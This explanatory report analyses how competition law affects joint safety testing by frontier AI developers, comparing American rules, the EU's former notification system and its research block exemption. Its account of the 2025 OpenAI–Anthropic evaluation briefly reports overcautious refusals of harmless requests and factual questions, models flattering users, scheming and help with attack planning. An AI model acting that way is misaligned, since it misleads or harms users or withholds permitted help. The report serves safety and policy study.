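# Notification and exemption rules for joint safety testing by frontier AI developers

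## What joint safety testing is and how competition law reaches it

Frontier AI developers, of which the best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each tests its own models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. In joint safety testing, two or more competing developers test each other's models, or pool tests, staff or results for that purpose. The main appeal is that people outside a company tend to try things its own staff did not think of. However, joint testing involves an agreement between competitors, and such agreements attract scrutiny under competition law (antitrust law in American usage).

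A legislature can write an exemption, a rule that permits conduct that would otherwise breach competition law. It then has to decide whether developers must notify a public authority of their joint testing before they start, within a few weeks of starting, or not at all. If they don't have to notify anyone, they must justify the testing only if someone challenges it. Timing matters because a useful test may last three weeks, while a lawsuit over it may last several years.

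### The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests, with few changes, on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through the public API, the interface that any outside programmer can pay to use, but each relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model and would have blocked the test prompts. They exchanged results before publishing, to catch misunderstandings, and released their reports on the same day in August.

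Anthropic's most laborious test used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. The auditor invented a scenario and played the user in a long conversation with the model being tested. Another Claude model then scored the transcript, which in nearly all cases did not reveal the tested model's identity. The scores are averages over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including planning attacks on sporting events, when the operator's instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own best models or better, though it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, against under 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. Anthropic's headline summary slightly overstates o4-mini's performance by grouping it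 with o3, because the auditor found o4-mini worse on many measures.

OpenAI found the Claude models good at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced errors but made the models less useful. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Both companies caution that differences in access rule out exact comparisons, since Anthropic, for instance, could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

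All of these models were already on sale. This limited the exercise's safety value, since customers were already exposed to any flaws the testers found. It also made the exercise fairly innocuous under competition law, because neither company learned anything about a product the other had yet to launch. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises the possibility that fear of regulators explains the restriction to released models. Bowman and colleagues give practical reasons for their selection. They chose widely used models and left out o3-pro because their software did not work well with it.

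OpenAI has since agreed to give wider access to testers who are not rivals. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four independent evaluators will get deep access to its internal systems, and one of them, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models. Antitrust law may be what keeps competitors out, but concern about trade secrets could also explain the difference, because an independent evaluator is much less likely than a competitor to exploit them.

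### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, defining the agreement's scope took a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers.

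The scope is narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who is behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, or models acting on their own.

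Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as their own model evaluations, safeguards and incident planning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* records that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026. This is the lightest form of joint safety testing, in which developers pool results without access to one another's unreleased systems. The category of information closest to commercial secrets is capabilities of concern, because warning rivals about what a new model can do also tells them how good it is.

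Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Membership matters for competition law as well as safety, because a group of the largest firms that pools useful knowledge can put everyone outside it at a disadvantage.

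### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints, and they use two rules to decide which restraints are unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements, typically those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, without inquiring into their effects. Under the rule of reason, the court looks at the facts and weighs the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits.

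Most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, and joint testing most likely would too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule even to output restrictions, either because they have little experience with the type of arrangement or because the product requires some cooperation to exist. The Supreme Court's example of such a product was college sport, where teams must agree on the rules before they can compete. The first reason could apply to joint testing, since judges have little experience of AI companies testing each other's models.

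Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition, which leaves less room for safety arguments than the name suggests. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that justification. One of the anonymous antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents agencies from offsetting lost competition with safety benefits, and Just Security likewise warns that public-safety justifications fare badly. Developers would probably do better to argue that joint testing gives customers a more reliable product, which is a benefit to competition, than to argue that it protects the public.

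Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring a case. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil suits, but only the Department can prosecute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own state's law. Private parties bring most of the suits, and a private claimant that wins recovers three times its proven loss (treble damages) plus its legal costs. A reassuring statement from a federal agency therefore offers limited comfort, because it does not bind a state or a rival. The private risk is already real, at least for coordinated slowdowns. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress.

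### The European rules

The main provision in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. If one developer tells another which month it will launch a model, and the other plans around that date, the two may have broken the rule even though neither promised anything. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official said in March 2026, when discussing pricing software, that the Commission need not show a formal agreement because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

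Article 101(3) exempts an arrangement from the prohibition if it meets all four of the following conditions. The arrangement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit. The parties must not gain the power to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

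Joint testing seems likely to meet the first two conditions, since finding a dangerous flaw is technical progress and users benefit when the developer fixes it. A careless arrangement would fail the indispensability condition. Testers need access to a model to learn whether it will help someone make a nerve agent, but they do not need to know its price or launch date. The fourth condition becomes harder to meet as more of the leading developers join. European law also differs from American law in one respect that matters for delays. An agreement whose object is to restrict competition can in principle qualify under Article 101(3), though such agreements seldom do in practice, whereas an American court applying the per se rule will not consider justifications.

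### Findings, secrets and delays

Developers who cooperate on safety may do three rather different things, and the legal risk rises steeply from one to the next.

Exchanging technical findings is the safest form of joint testing under competition law. A rival learns little about another company's commercial plans from a jailbreak that works on several models, a method for detecting deception or a record of how a model failed a test. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such exchanges with sharing information about computer-security threats, which American agencies have long regarded as unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

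Exchanging competitively sensitive information is riskier. Such information helps rivals predict and match one another's conduct, and includes prices, costs, release dates and training plans. Testing an unreleased model tends to disclose some of it, even if no one intends it, because the testers learn that the model exists, roughly how capable it is and, from its state, about when it will ship. The usual precautions are to define the project narrowly, keep the testers away from the people who set prices and launch dates, and have each company keep making its own commercial decisions.

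Agreements to postpone or limit the training, release or use of models, known here as coordinated delay, carry the most legal risk because they resemble restrictions of output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* treats them that way, and according to Just Security, a coordinated limit on releases could fall under the per se rule.

Felstead analyzes "coordinated pausing", a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, which shows how easily testing can lead to delay. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and notifies the others, which then stop similar work until the developers have investigated and put precautions in place. Section 1 does not apply if each company truly decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but a contract that obliges them to stop is an agreement. So a developer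 that postpones its launch after reading a rival's alarming test report is probably safe from a section 1 claim, while one that promised beforehand to postpone is exposed to such a claim, even if the delay is the same length.

### How good is the evidence that the law deters testing?

Developers say that competition law discourages joint safety testing. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, saying that clarity would help settle "whether and how" developers could collaborate on safety standards. Felstead argues that the perception of risk can be enough to deter a company, which may avoid a project it could defend in court because it does not want to be sued.

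Just Security describes how antitrust concerns might keep a researcher from contacting a competitor. She finds a flaw that probably affects the competitor's model too. Whether she may call her counterpart there depends on exactly what they would discuss, so her company's lawyers cannot give researchers general permission. A busy researcher drops the idea rather than go through a legal review. Employees of some leading developers have said off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of collaboration.

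Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the most specific testimony, which concerns distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, and that even discussing how to detect it required caution. His written statement to a House subcommittee in June 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), is milder. In it, he asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and says guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

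These sources provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The developers would gain from an exemption, and the Forum is their own organisation. The Just Security article discloses that its writers had earlier drafted a legislative proposal and that their institute advised the sponsors of a July 2026 bill that would protect such collaboration. Felstead has no such stake, but he relies partly on Anthropic's statements, so his account does not count as a separate observation. Just Security also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may hold the companies back. A developer that does not want to show a competitor its next model has a reason to cite competition law instead.

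The companies' conduct suggests that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle to joint work, despite what they say. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. Even so, the Forum's members signed their agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. In April 2026 Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against distillation by Chinese firms. That report seems inconsistent with Just Security's statement that American companies are not collaborating on the issue.

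In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that same week that no frontier developer had asked to meet him. Companies later approached Congress and federal regulators, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them as seeking legal protection for a coordinated slowdown, which is different from testing.

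The fear still has some basis. Semafor also quotes the Justice Department's then acting antitrust chief as saying that his staff monitor collaboration among AI companies. Most plausibly, the law discourages quick, informal contact between researchers, and discourages talk of delay much more. It has evidently been a manageable obstacle to structured tests of released models, at least for companies with large legal departments. There is little evidence about its effect on tests of unreleased models. A documented case of lawyers stopping a test that both companies' researchers wanted would help a great deal. Meserole's remark comes closest, but it concerns distillation.

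### Developers A and B, and four ways to time a notice

An invented example makes the legal regimes easier to compare. Developer A has 30% of its market and developer B has 20% of the same market. They want to test each other's unreleased models for 21 days and exchange the results. They make no promise about when either will launch. Some time later a rival sues, saying that the arrangement broke competition law and cost it $100 million. (Since a rival normally gains when its competitors slow down, its best argument would be that A and B shut it out of something it needed, such as a set of tests that customers had come to expect.)

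A law that protects A and B could time its notice requirement in four ways:

- Prior approval. A and B apply to an authority and have no protection until it agrees. If it takes four months to answer, they either wait four months to run a three-week test or start at their own risk.
- Prior notice without approval. A and B tell the authority what they plan and may then begin, at once or after a short fixed wait, without needing a favourable answer. The authority can still object later.
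- After-the-fact notice. A and B start testing and tell the authority within a fixed period. If the period is longer than 21 days, the testing may be over before the authority hears of it.
- No notice, with later proof. A and B judge for themselves whether they meet the legal conditions, which lawyers call self-assessment. They tell nobody, and if the rival sues they have to prove that they were right.

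Retroactive clearance is a decision or rule that protects conduct from a date before the authority was told or ruled, and its role differs across the four approaches. Under prior approval it is optional. The law may backdate a favourable decision to the day of the application, or even to the first day of testing, which protects developers who started early, but only if the authority approves. Under prior notice it is rarely needed, because protection begins before the testing does, unless A and B forget to file and later ask to be excused. After-the-fact notice cannot work without it, because a notice that protected only later conduct would leave the first days of testing exposed, and a 21-day project may be over by the time notice is given. Under later proof no authority clears anything, but the effect is similar, since a court that accepts the defence in year three treats the conduct as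 lawful from day one, although A and B do not know the outcome until then.

The amount at stake depends on a separate choice about how strong the protection is. Without any protection, a rival that proved its whole claim in an American court would collect $300 million plus legal costs. A law that removed only the trebling would reduce the damages to $100 million. That is roughly what a European court could award, with interest, because European courts compensate for the loss without multiplying it. A full exemption would reduce the damages to zero if A and B had kept to its conditions. If they had also agreed to postpone a launch if a test failed, they would need an exemption that covers coordinated delay as well.

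## The European Union's notification system, 1962 to 2004, and its replacement

From 1962 to 2004, companies that wanted an exemption from the European ban on restrictive agreements (then Article 85, now Article 101) had to ask the European Commission, the executive body of what was then the European Economic Community. The treaty's negotiators had disagreed about how the exemption should work. Some wanted an authority to approve each agreement, as German law required for agreements between competitors. Others preferred the French approach, under which an agreement that met the legal conditions was valid from the start. According to the Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), the negotiators settled on wording that allowed either approach and left the choice to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

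The Council chose approval mainly because the Commission knew little about the agreements companies were making. Its staff were unfamiliar with the markets they were supposed to police, victims of cartels seldom thought of complaining, and Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law. If companies had to report their agreements to get an exemption, the Commission would at least find out what was in them.

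### How Regulation 17 worked

The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) required companies to notify the Commission of an agreement before it could be exempted from the ban, but imposed no general duty to report agreements. Companies confident that their agreement fell outside the ban could keep quiet or ask the Commission to certify that it saw no reason to act, which lawyers called negative clearance. Article 9(1) gave the Commission the sole power to grant exemptions, so national courts and competition authorities could apply only the ban.

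Under Article 15(5), the Commission could not fine companies for anything they did between notifying an agreement and receiving its decision, as long as they stayed within the activity they had described. This protection was valuable because fines could reach 10% of a company's turnover in the previous year. It ended if the Commission told the companies, after a preliminary examination, that it thought the agreement was unlawful and did not qualify for exemption. Companies that gave misleading information in a notification risked a small separate fine, and the Commission could revoke an exemption retroactively if they had obtained it by deceit.

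Article 6(1) required the Commission to name the date from which an exemption took effect, and that date could not be earlier than the notification. Suppose developers A and B had begun their 21-day test on 1 March and notified it on 11 March. Even if the Commission eventually approved everything they did, the exemption could cover only 11 to 21 March. If the testing restricted competition, the first ten days would remain unlawful, however useful the testing was. The Commission could fine A and B for those days, and a rival could sue over them.

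This system combined prior notice with prior approval. For the purpose of the Commission's fines, A and B could start on the day they filed. For other purposes they needed approval, because a restrictive agreement was void until the Commission exempted it. That would hardly matter between A and B, who are unlikely to want to enforce a three-week testing agreement against each other. It would matter more if the rival sued for damages, because the national court could not accept the exemption as a defence until the Commission had granted it, although the court could pause the case to wait for the Commission's decision.

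Agreements that already existed in 1962 got better terms. For most kinds of agreement, if the companies notified the Commission before 1 August of that year, both the exemption and the protection from fines could cover the period before notification. If an old agreement did not qualify for exemption, the companies could drop or amend it, and the Commission could then limit the period for which the ban applied. Companies therefore had good reason to file their old agreements quickly, including ones that might not qualify.

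### Joint research without prior notice

Article 4(2) excused some agreements from notification because they seemed less likely to harm the common market. These included agreements that involved companies from only one member state and did not concern imports or exports, some two-party agreements on resale terms or patent licences, and agreements whose sole object was to develop uniform standards. The original 1962 wording also covered agreements whose sole object was "joint research for improvement of techniques", provided that every party could access and use the results.

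Such an agreement still needed an exemption if it restricted competition, and only the Commission could grant one. But Article 6(2) lifted the ban on backdating. The European Commission explains that it could exempt the agreement from the day the companies concluded it, even if they notified it late. So they could run a joint research project and notify the agreement only when someone challenged it.

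A and B would probably have qualified, because they share their results and finding out how a model fails is plausibly research for the improvement of techniques. A promise to postpone a launch after a failed test could have disqualified them, since joint research would no longer have been the agreement's sole object. Limits on use like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement might also have disqualified them, because each party had to be able to use the results.

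Companies that relied on Article 4(2) and did not notify their research agreement also had no protection from fines, because that protection began with notification. If the Commission later found that the agreement failed the conditions for exemption, it could fine them for the whole period. They could notify voluntarily under the regulation, and a cautious company might well have done so. The Commission could also demand to see unnotified agreements of this kind during an inquiry into a whole sector.

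In 1999 the Commission considered extending Article 4(2) to many more agreements. It accepted that this would give late filers more legal certainty without weakening supervision, because the Commission could still prohibit an agreement that failed the conditions. It rejected the idea because national courts and authorities would still have been unable to grant exemptions. That objection concerns who can grant exemptions and does not count against backdating them.

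### A backlog of 37,450 cases

By 1967, the Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases, which it says began to build up in 1963. The generous terms for old agreements probably explain part of the rush to notify. The Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, had warned in March 1961 that administrative work might overload the Commission and keep it from examining agreements seriously. The Commission later conceded that the committee had been right.

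By the late 1990s, to adopt a formal decision the Commission had to investigate, publish a notice in 11 languages so that outsiders could comment, consult a committee of national officials, and then publish the decision in 11 languages. In 1998 it had about 153 officials working on competition cases, while the member states together had about 1,222 (the White Paper describes these figures as only indicative). About 6% of the cases the Commission closed ended in a formal decision. Between 1988 and 1998, it opened only 13% of new cases on its own initiative, and the rest came from notifications and complaints.

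Some companies also notified agreements merely to suspend or delay national investigations, as the law firm WilmerHale (2002) described. When a national authority began to investigate an agreement, the companies could notify it to the Commission. If the Commission then opened proceedings, the national authority automatically lost jurisdiction, and national courts could pause their cases until the Commission decided. The Commission announced in 1997 that it would not give such filings priority, but it could not remove the incentive while it alone could grant exemptions.

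### Comfort letters

From the early 1970s, Commission officials dealt with much of the load by sending comfort letters. A director in the competition department signed each letter, telling the companies either that the ban did not appear to apply to their agreement or that the agreement qualified for exemption. This generally avoided the public notice and the committee and reduced the translation work. By the late 1990s the department was sending 150 to 200 letters a year. Over 90% of notifications ended informally, with officials either sending a comfort letter or simply closing the file.

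Clearing the 1967 backlog at 200 letters a year would have taken 187 years, so the letters cannot have been the main remedy. The Commission also published notices explaining which agreements fell outside the ban and adopted block exemptions, which cover every agreement of a given type that meets published conditions. It credits the block exemptions with a considerable drop in individual applications.

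A comfort letter had little legal force. In *Lancôme v Etos* (1980), the Court of Justice held that these letters were not exemption decisions and did not bind national courts, which could consider them only as one fact among others. Two developers might therefore hold a letter stating that their joint testing qualified for exemption, and a national court might still treat the agreement as unlawful because the court had no power to exempt it.

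The European Commission nevertheless reports that the letters "worked very well and won general acceptance". The Commission wrote the letters, so its judgment isn't impartial, but companies did keep applying. It also admits the process was not very open. It seldom published a notice before sending a letter, so a competitor that objected to the agreement might not hear of it in time to comment.

### Why cartels did not notify

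A deeper problem than the backlog was that the companies with the most to hide did not notify their agreements. A price-fixing cartel has almost no chance of an exemption, and notifying would give the Commission the evidence against it. A company with a harmless agreement pays some legal fees and gets protection from fines, and perhaps a comfort letter. The authority therefore spends its time reading harmless agreements while cartels continue undisturbed. *Trawling for Minnows* (Neven, Seabright and Papandropoulos, 1998) examined how the Commission investigated agreements and reached its decisions.

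The Commission eventually accepted this argument. It stated in the White Paper that companies almost never notified the most serious restrictions. In more than 35 years, it had adopted only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about, or about one for every 4,000 cases in the 1967 backlog alone. It had also rarely used its power to withdraw the protection from fines.

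The figure of nine is weaker evidence than it appears. It excludes notified agreements that the Commission prohibited after a complaint. An overworked authority that read few files closely would also have prohibited few agreements, even if many of those notified were harmful. And some companies may have dropped the worst clauses while talking to officials, a benefit of notification not included in the count. The argument from incentives is more persuasive than the number, since it is hard to see why a cartel would have notified its agreement.

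That is a reason not to rely on notification to catch cartels, but notification had other uses. The European Commission credits the system with creating a "culture of competition" in Europe and a consistent body of precedents. In 1962 hardly anyone could predict which agreements would qualify for exemption. Each notification showed officials what companies wanted to do and why, and the resulting decisions showed other companies where the limits were. The companies that filed also got some reassurance, though often only a letter.

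By 1999 the Commission thought this work was largely done. It argued that after 35 years of decisions, companies and their lawyers could judge most agreements for themselves, and that it therefore learned little from notifications, which cost companies a lot. This argument seems right for distribution contracts and patent licences, but it is much less convincing for joint safety testing. There is no comparable body of decisions on such testing, and officials may know almost as little about it as their predecessors knew about European industry in 1962.

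A notification system for joint safety testing would also be unlikely to build up a backlog like the Commission's. Regulation 17 applied to agreements across almost the entire economy, first of six countries and eventually of fifteen. There are only a few frontier developers, and even if every pair of the Frontier Model Forum's six members notified a separate testing agreement, an authority would receive 15 notifications. The selection problem would remain, because two developers that secretly agreed to delay their models would not report the delay, whatever they filed about their testing.

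### What the Commission considered instead

Before deciding to abolish notification, the Commission considered a milder reform. Some block exemptions already let companies notify an agreement that was neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded, and the agreement became exempt if the Commission did not oppose it within six months. Extending this procedure to all agreements would have given companies a firm deadline. The Commission objected that many more companies would then notify, that it lacked the staff to examine large numbers of cases in time, and that national authorities would still be left out. Only the last objection would apply strongly to a rule for a handful of AI developers, though six months would still be far too long for a 21-day test.

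The Commission wanted to keep prior approval only for joint ventures in which companies share production and invest heavily, because an authority would find them difficult to unravel afterwards. Joint testing involves little investment, and A and B could stop at any time, but they would keep what they had learned. If A's testers found out when B planned to launch its next model, no later order could remove that knowledge. The Commission's reasoning therefore supports some advance control over what the testers may see, though perhaps not over the testing as a whole.

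### Self-assessment since 2004

The Council adopted Regulation 1/2003 in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 May 2004, the day the European Union grew from 15 to 25 members. In its explanatory memorandum for the proposal (reproduced by EU Monitor), the Commission had called approval by a single body "completely unsustainable" in a union of that size because potentially thousands of agreements would need clearance.

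Under Article 1 of the new regulation, an agreement that meets the four conditions for exemption is lawful as soon as the companies make it and needs no approval. National courts and competition authorities can now apply the exemption as well as the ban.

Under Article 2, if the rival sues A and B, it must first prove that their testing restricted competition. A and B have to prove that the testing meets all four conditions only if the rival succeeds. The hardest condition to prove years later may be that the restrictions were indispensable. A and B would want records made at the time of the testing that show why it required access to unreleased models and how they kept launch dates and prices from the testers.

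One advantage of the new system for a developer that wants to move quickly is that the date of notification no longer matters. An urgent test is as lawful as one that lawyers have planned for months, provided it meets the conditions. A national court can also accept the exemption as a defence without waiting for the Commission.

But A and B can no longer protect themselves from fines by filing a notification, as they could under Regulation 17 even if the Commission later refused the exemption. Now they must rely on their own judgement, and if they get it wrong, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their turnover. The Commission acknowledged in 1999 that companies would have to "take on added responsibility" in return for less paperwork. Companies can accept this trade more easily for a familiar kind of contract than for one that no authority or court has assessed.

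The Commission also hoped that ending notification would free its staff to pursue cartels. It adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). That is about 11 a year. How much of this activity the reform made possible is hard to judge without a comparable figure for the years before 2004.

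### Article 10 decisions and guidance letters

Regulation 1/2003 left the Commission two ways to reassure companies about a particular agreement. The first is a formal decision under Article 10 that Article 101 does not apply, either because the agreement falls outside the ban or because it meets the conditions for exemption. In the White Paper, the Commission had planned such decisions for exceptional cases that raised a new question on which the market needed guidance. Joint safety testing would fit that description well. However, companies cannot apply for these decisions, because the Commission makes them only on its own initiative and in the public interest. It appears never to have made one.

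Companies can also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on a new or unresolved question. Like a comfort letter, it is an opinion that does not bind national courts. The Commission relaxed the conditions for requesting one in 2022, partly to help companies that wanted to cooperate on environmental goals. It issued its first two letters nearly three years later, on 9 July 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements*, 2025).

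One letter concerned an agreement to reduce carbon dioxide emissions in European ports. The other concerned a group of manufacturers that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patented technology required by industry standards. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) describes both letters as allowing the companies to go ahead with their cooperation in compliance with competition law.

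BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Thyssenkrupp and Volkswagen had requested the licensing letter in December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies rules for "licencing negotiation groups"*. They waited about seven months, roughly ten times the length of A and B's 21-day test. This is only one case, and a request about a possible biological weapons risk might get a faster answer. But nothing in the record so far suggests that developers could rely on getting a letter before a short test ended. A letter would be more useful for a standing arrangement, in which A and B described their method and safeguards once and then tested each new model on the same terms.

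Part of the drop from the 150 to 200 comfort letters a year under Regulation 17 reflects lower demand. Companies used to notify because they could not get an exemption otherwise, but today they can go ahead without contacting the Commission. Many probably prefer to do so, since asking for guidance draws an authority's attention to the agreement.

The Commission is now revising Regulation 1/2003, but the revision mostly concerns investigations. From July to October 2025, the Commission consulted the public on matters such as compulsory interviews, inspections of business records, temporary orders during a case and cooperation between national authorities. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to national officials that November, does not list guidance letters among the consultation topics. Under its timetable, the Commission would adopt a proposal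 in the third quarter of 2026 and the Council would adopt the new regulation in 2027 or 2028.

The proposal seems to be late. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) does not list it among the main competition developments of September and October 2026. Even if the Council keeps to the original timetable, developers that want to test each other's models in Europe before 2027 will have to judge for themselves whether the testing is legal.

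## The European block exemption for research and development

Companies that must judge their own agreements under Article 101 have an easier task if a Commission block exemption covers them, because they only have to check the agreement against published conditions. They do not apply for anything, and officials may never hear of the agreement. According to an opinion in Case 32/65 before the Court of Justice (reproduced on lagen.nu), the first power to grant such exemptions came from the search for a quicker way to handle the notifications of the 1960s.

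Research agreements have had a block exemption since 1985. The current version, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066*, took effect on 1 July 2023 and lasts for 12 years.

### Protection from the first day

An agreement that meets the regulation's conditions is exempt as soon as the parties make it. If a rival sues, the parties need to show only that the agreement meets those conditions. They do not have to prove that customers benefited or that each restriction was indispensable, because the regulation is based on the assumption that qualifying agreements generally satisfy Article 101(3).

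The European Commission and national competition authorities can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, but they must first show that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions of Article 101(3). They might withdraw it, for example, if the agreement left outsiders little scope for their own research or if few independent projects remained in the field. According to the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, withdrawal affects only the future. It would therefore be of little use against a 21-day test that had already ended. The guidelines cite only two decisions in which the Commission used this power, from 1991 and 1992.

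Companies that never met the conditions are in a much worse position. Suppose two developers believe they qualify, but a court finds three years later that their market share was slightly too high. The block exemption never covered their testing. They can still argue that the testing was lawful under the general rules, but only with whatever records they kept.

### Does testing a rival's model count as joint research?

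The regulation defines research and development to include "technical testing of products or processes", as well as systematic study, experimentation and other work aimed at acquiring know-how about products. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities easily fits this definition.

The definition of a research *agreement* is harder to meet. The parties must be pursuing joint research and development of "contract products or contract technologies", which means products or technologies arising out of their joint work. B's model does not arise out of A's testing, because B built it before A's staff saw it. Read literally, the regulation counts evaluating a rival's finished model as research but does not exempt an agreement to do it.

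A and B could reply that their work does produce something. B may fix the flaws that A finds, and joint improvement of existing products is research cooperation under the guidelines. Or they may develop a new testing method, which would be a contract technology. Both arguments fit a project meant to produce a fix or a method better than one that ends with a report. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic looks like the harder case, because each company mostly ran existing tests on models the other already sold.

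The requirement that the research be "joint" is easier to meet. The parties can use a joint team, hire a third party together, or divide the work between them in any way they consider appropriate. Two developers that test each other's models seem to be dividing the work. Hiring an independent evaluator together would also qualify, and would keep each company's staff away from the other's unreleased model.

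### Access to results and know-how

The agreement must give every party full access to the final results as soon as they are available, for both further research and commercial use. A and B would want to exchange their results anyway, but full access is hard to reconcile with some sensible precautions.

Suppose B's testers find a series of prompts that gets A's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A would probably want B to use those prompts only to strengthen safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's members accept a similar limit on the information they exchange. The regulation lets developers divide up the commercial use of their results, for example by field, but it does not let them restrict further research. Developers who agree to a "safety research only" clause could therefore lose the exemption, even though the clause is meant to stop dangerous information from spreading.

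When the parties do not exploit the results jointly, the exemption also requires each party to give the other access to any existing know-how needed to use the results. For example, if developer A cannot reproduce a flaw without developer B's private testing software, B must let A use the software. B may charge for this access, but not so much that A is effectively shut out. B does not have to share its training methods unless A needs them to use the results.

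### The 25% limit

If two or more parties compete with each other, their combined share must not exceed 25% of the relevant product and technology markets when they make the agreement. A has 30% and B has 20%, so their combined share is twice the limit. A could not use the exemption with any competitor, and B could use it only with a competitor that had 5% or less.

Two smaller developers, C with 15% of the market and D with 8%, have a combined share of 23%, so they can test each other's models under the exemption if they meet its other conditions. They keep the exemption even if their sales then grow quickly, because their share is assessed on the date they made the agreement. The exemption lasts as long as the research does if the parties do not exploit the results jointly. If they do, it continues for seven years after the resulting product first goes on sale, far longer than most AI models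 stay in use. A standing agreement signed early might therefore protect C and D long after a new one would no longer qualify, provided that later tests are really part of the same project.

The calculation normally uses the value of sales in the previous calendar year, or a three-year average if that year was unrepresentative. Neither is very informative in a market where a company's position can change within months. The figures include the sales of parents and subsidiaries, but generally not those of shareholders without control. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and a stake of that size would not by itself add Microsoft's sales to OpenAI's.

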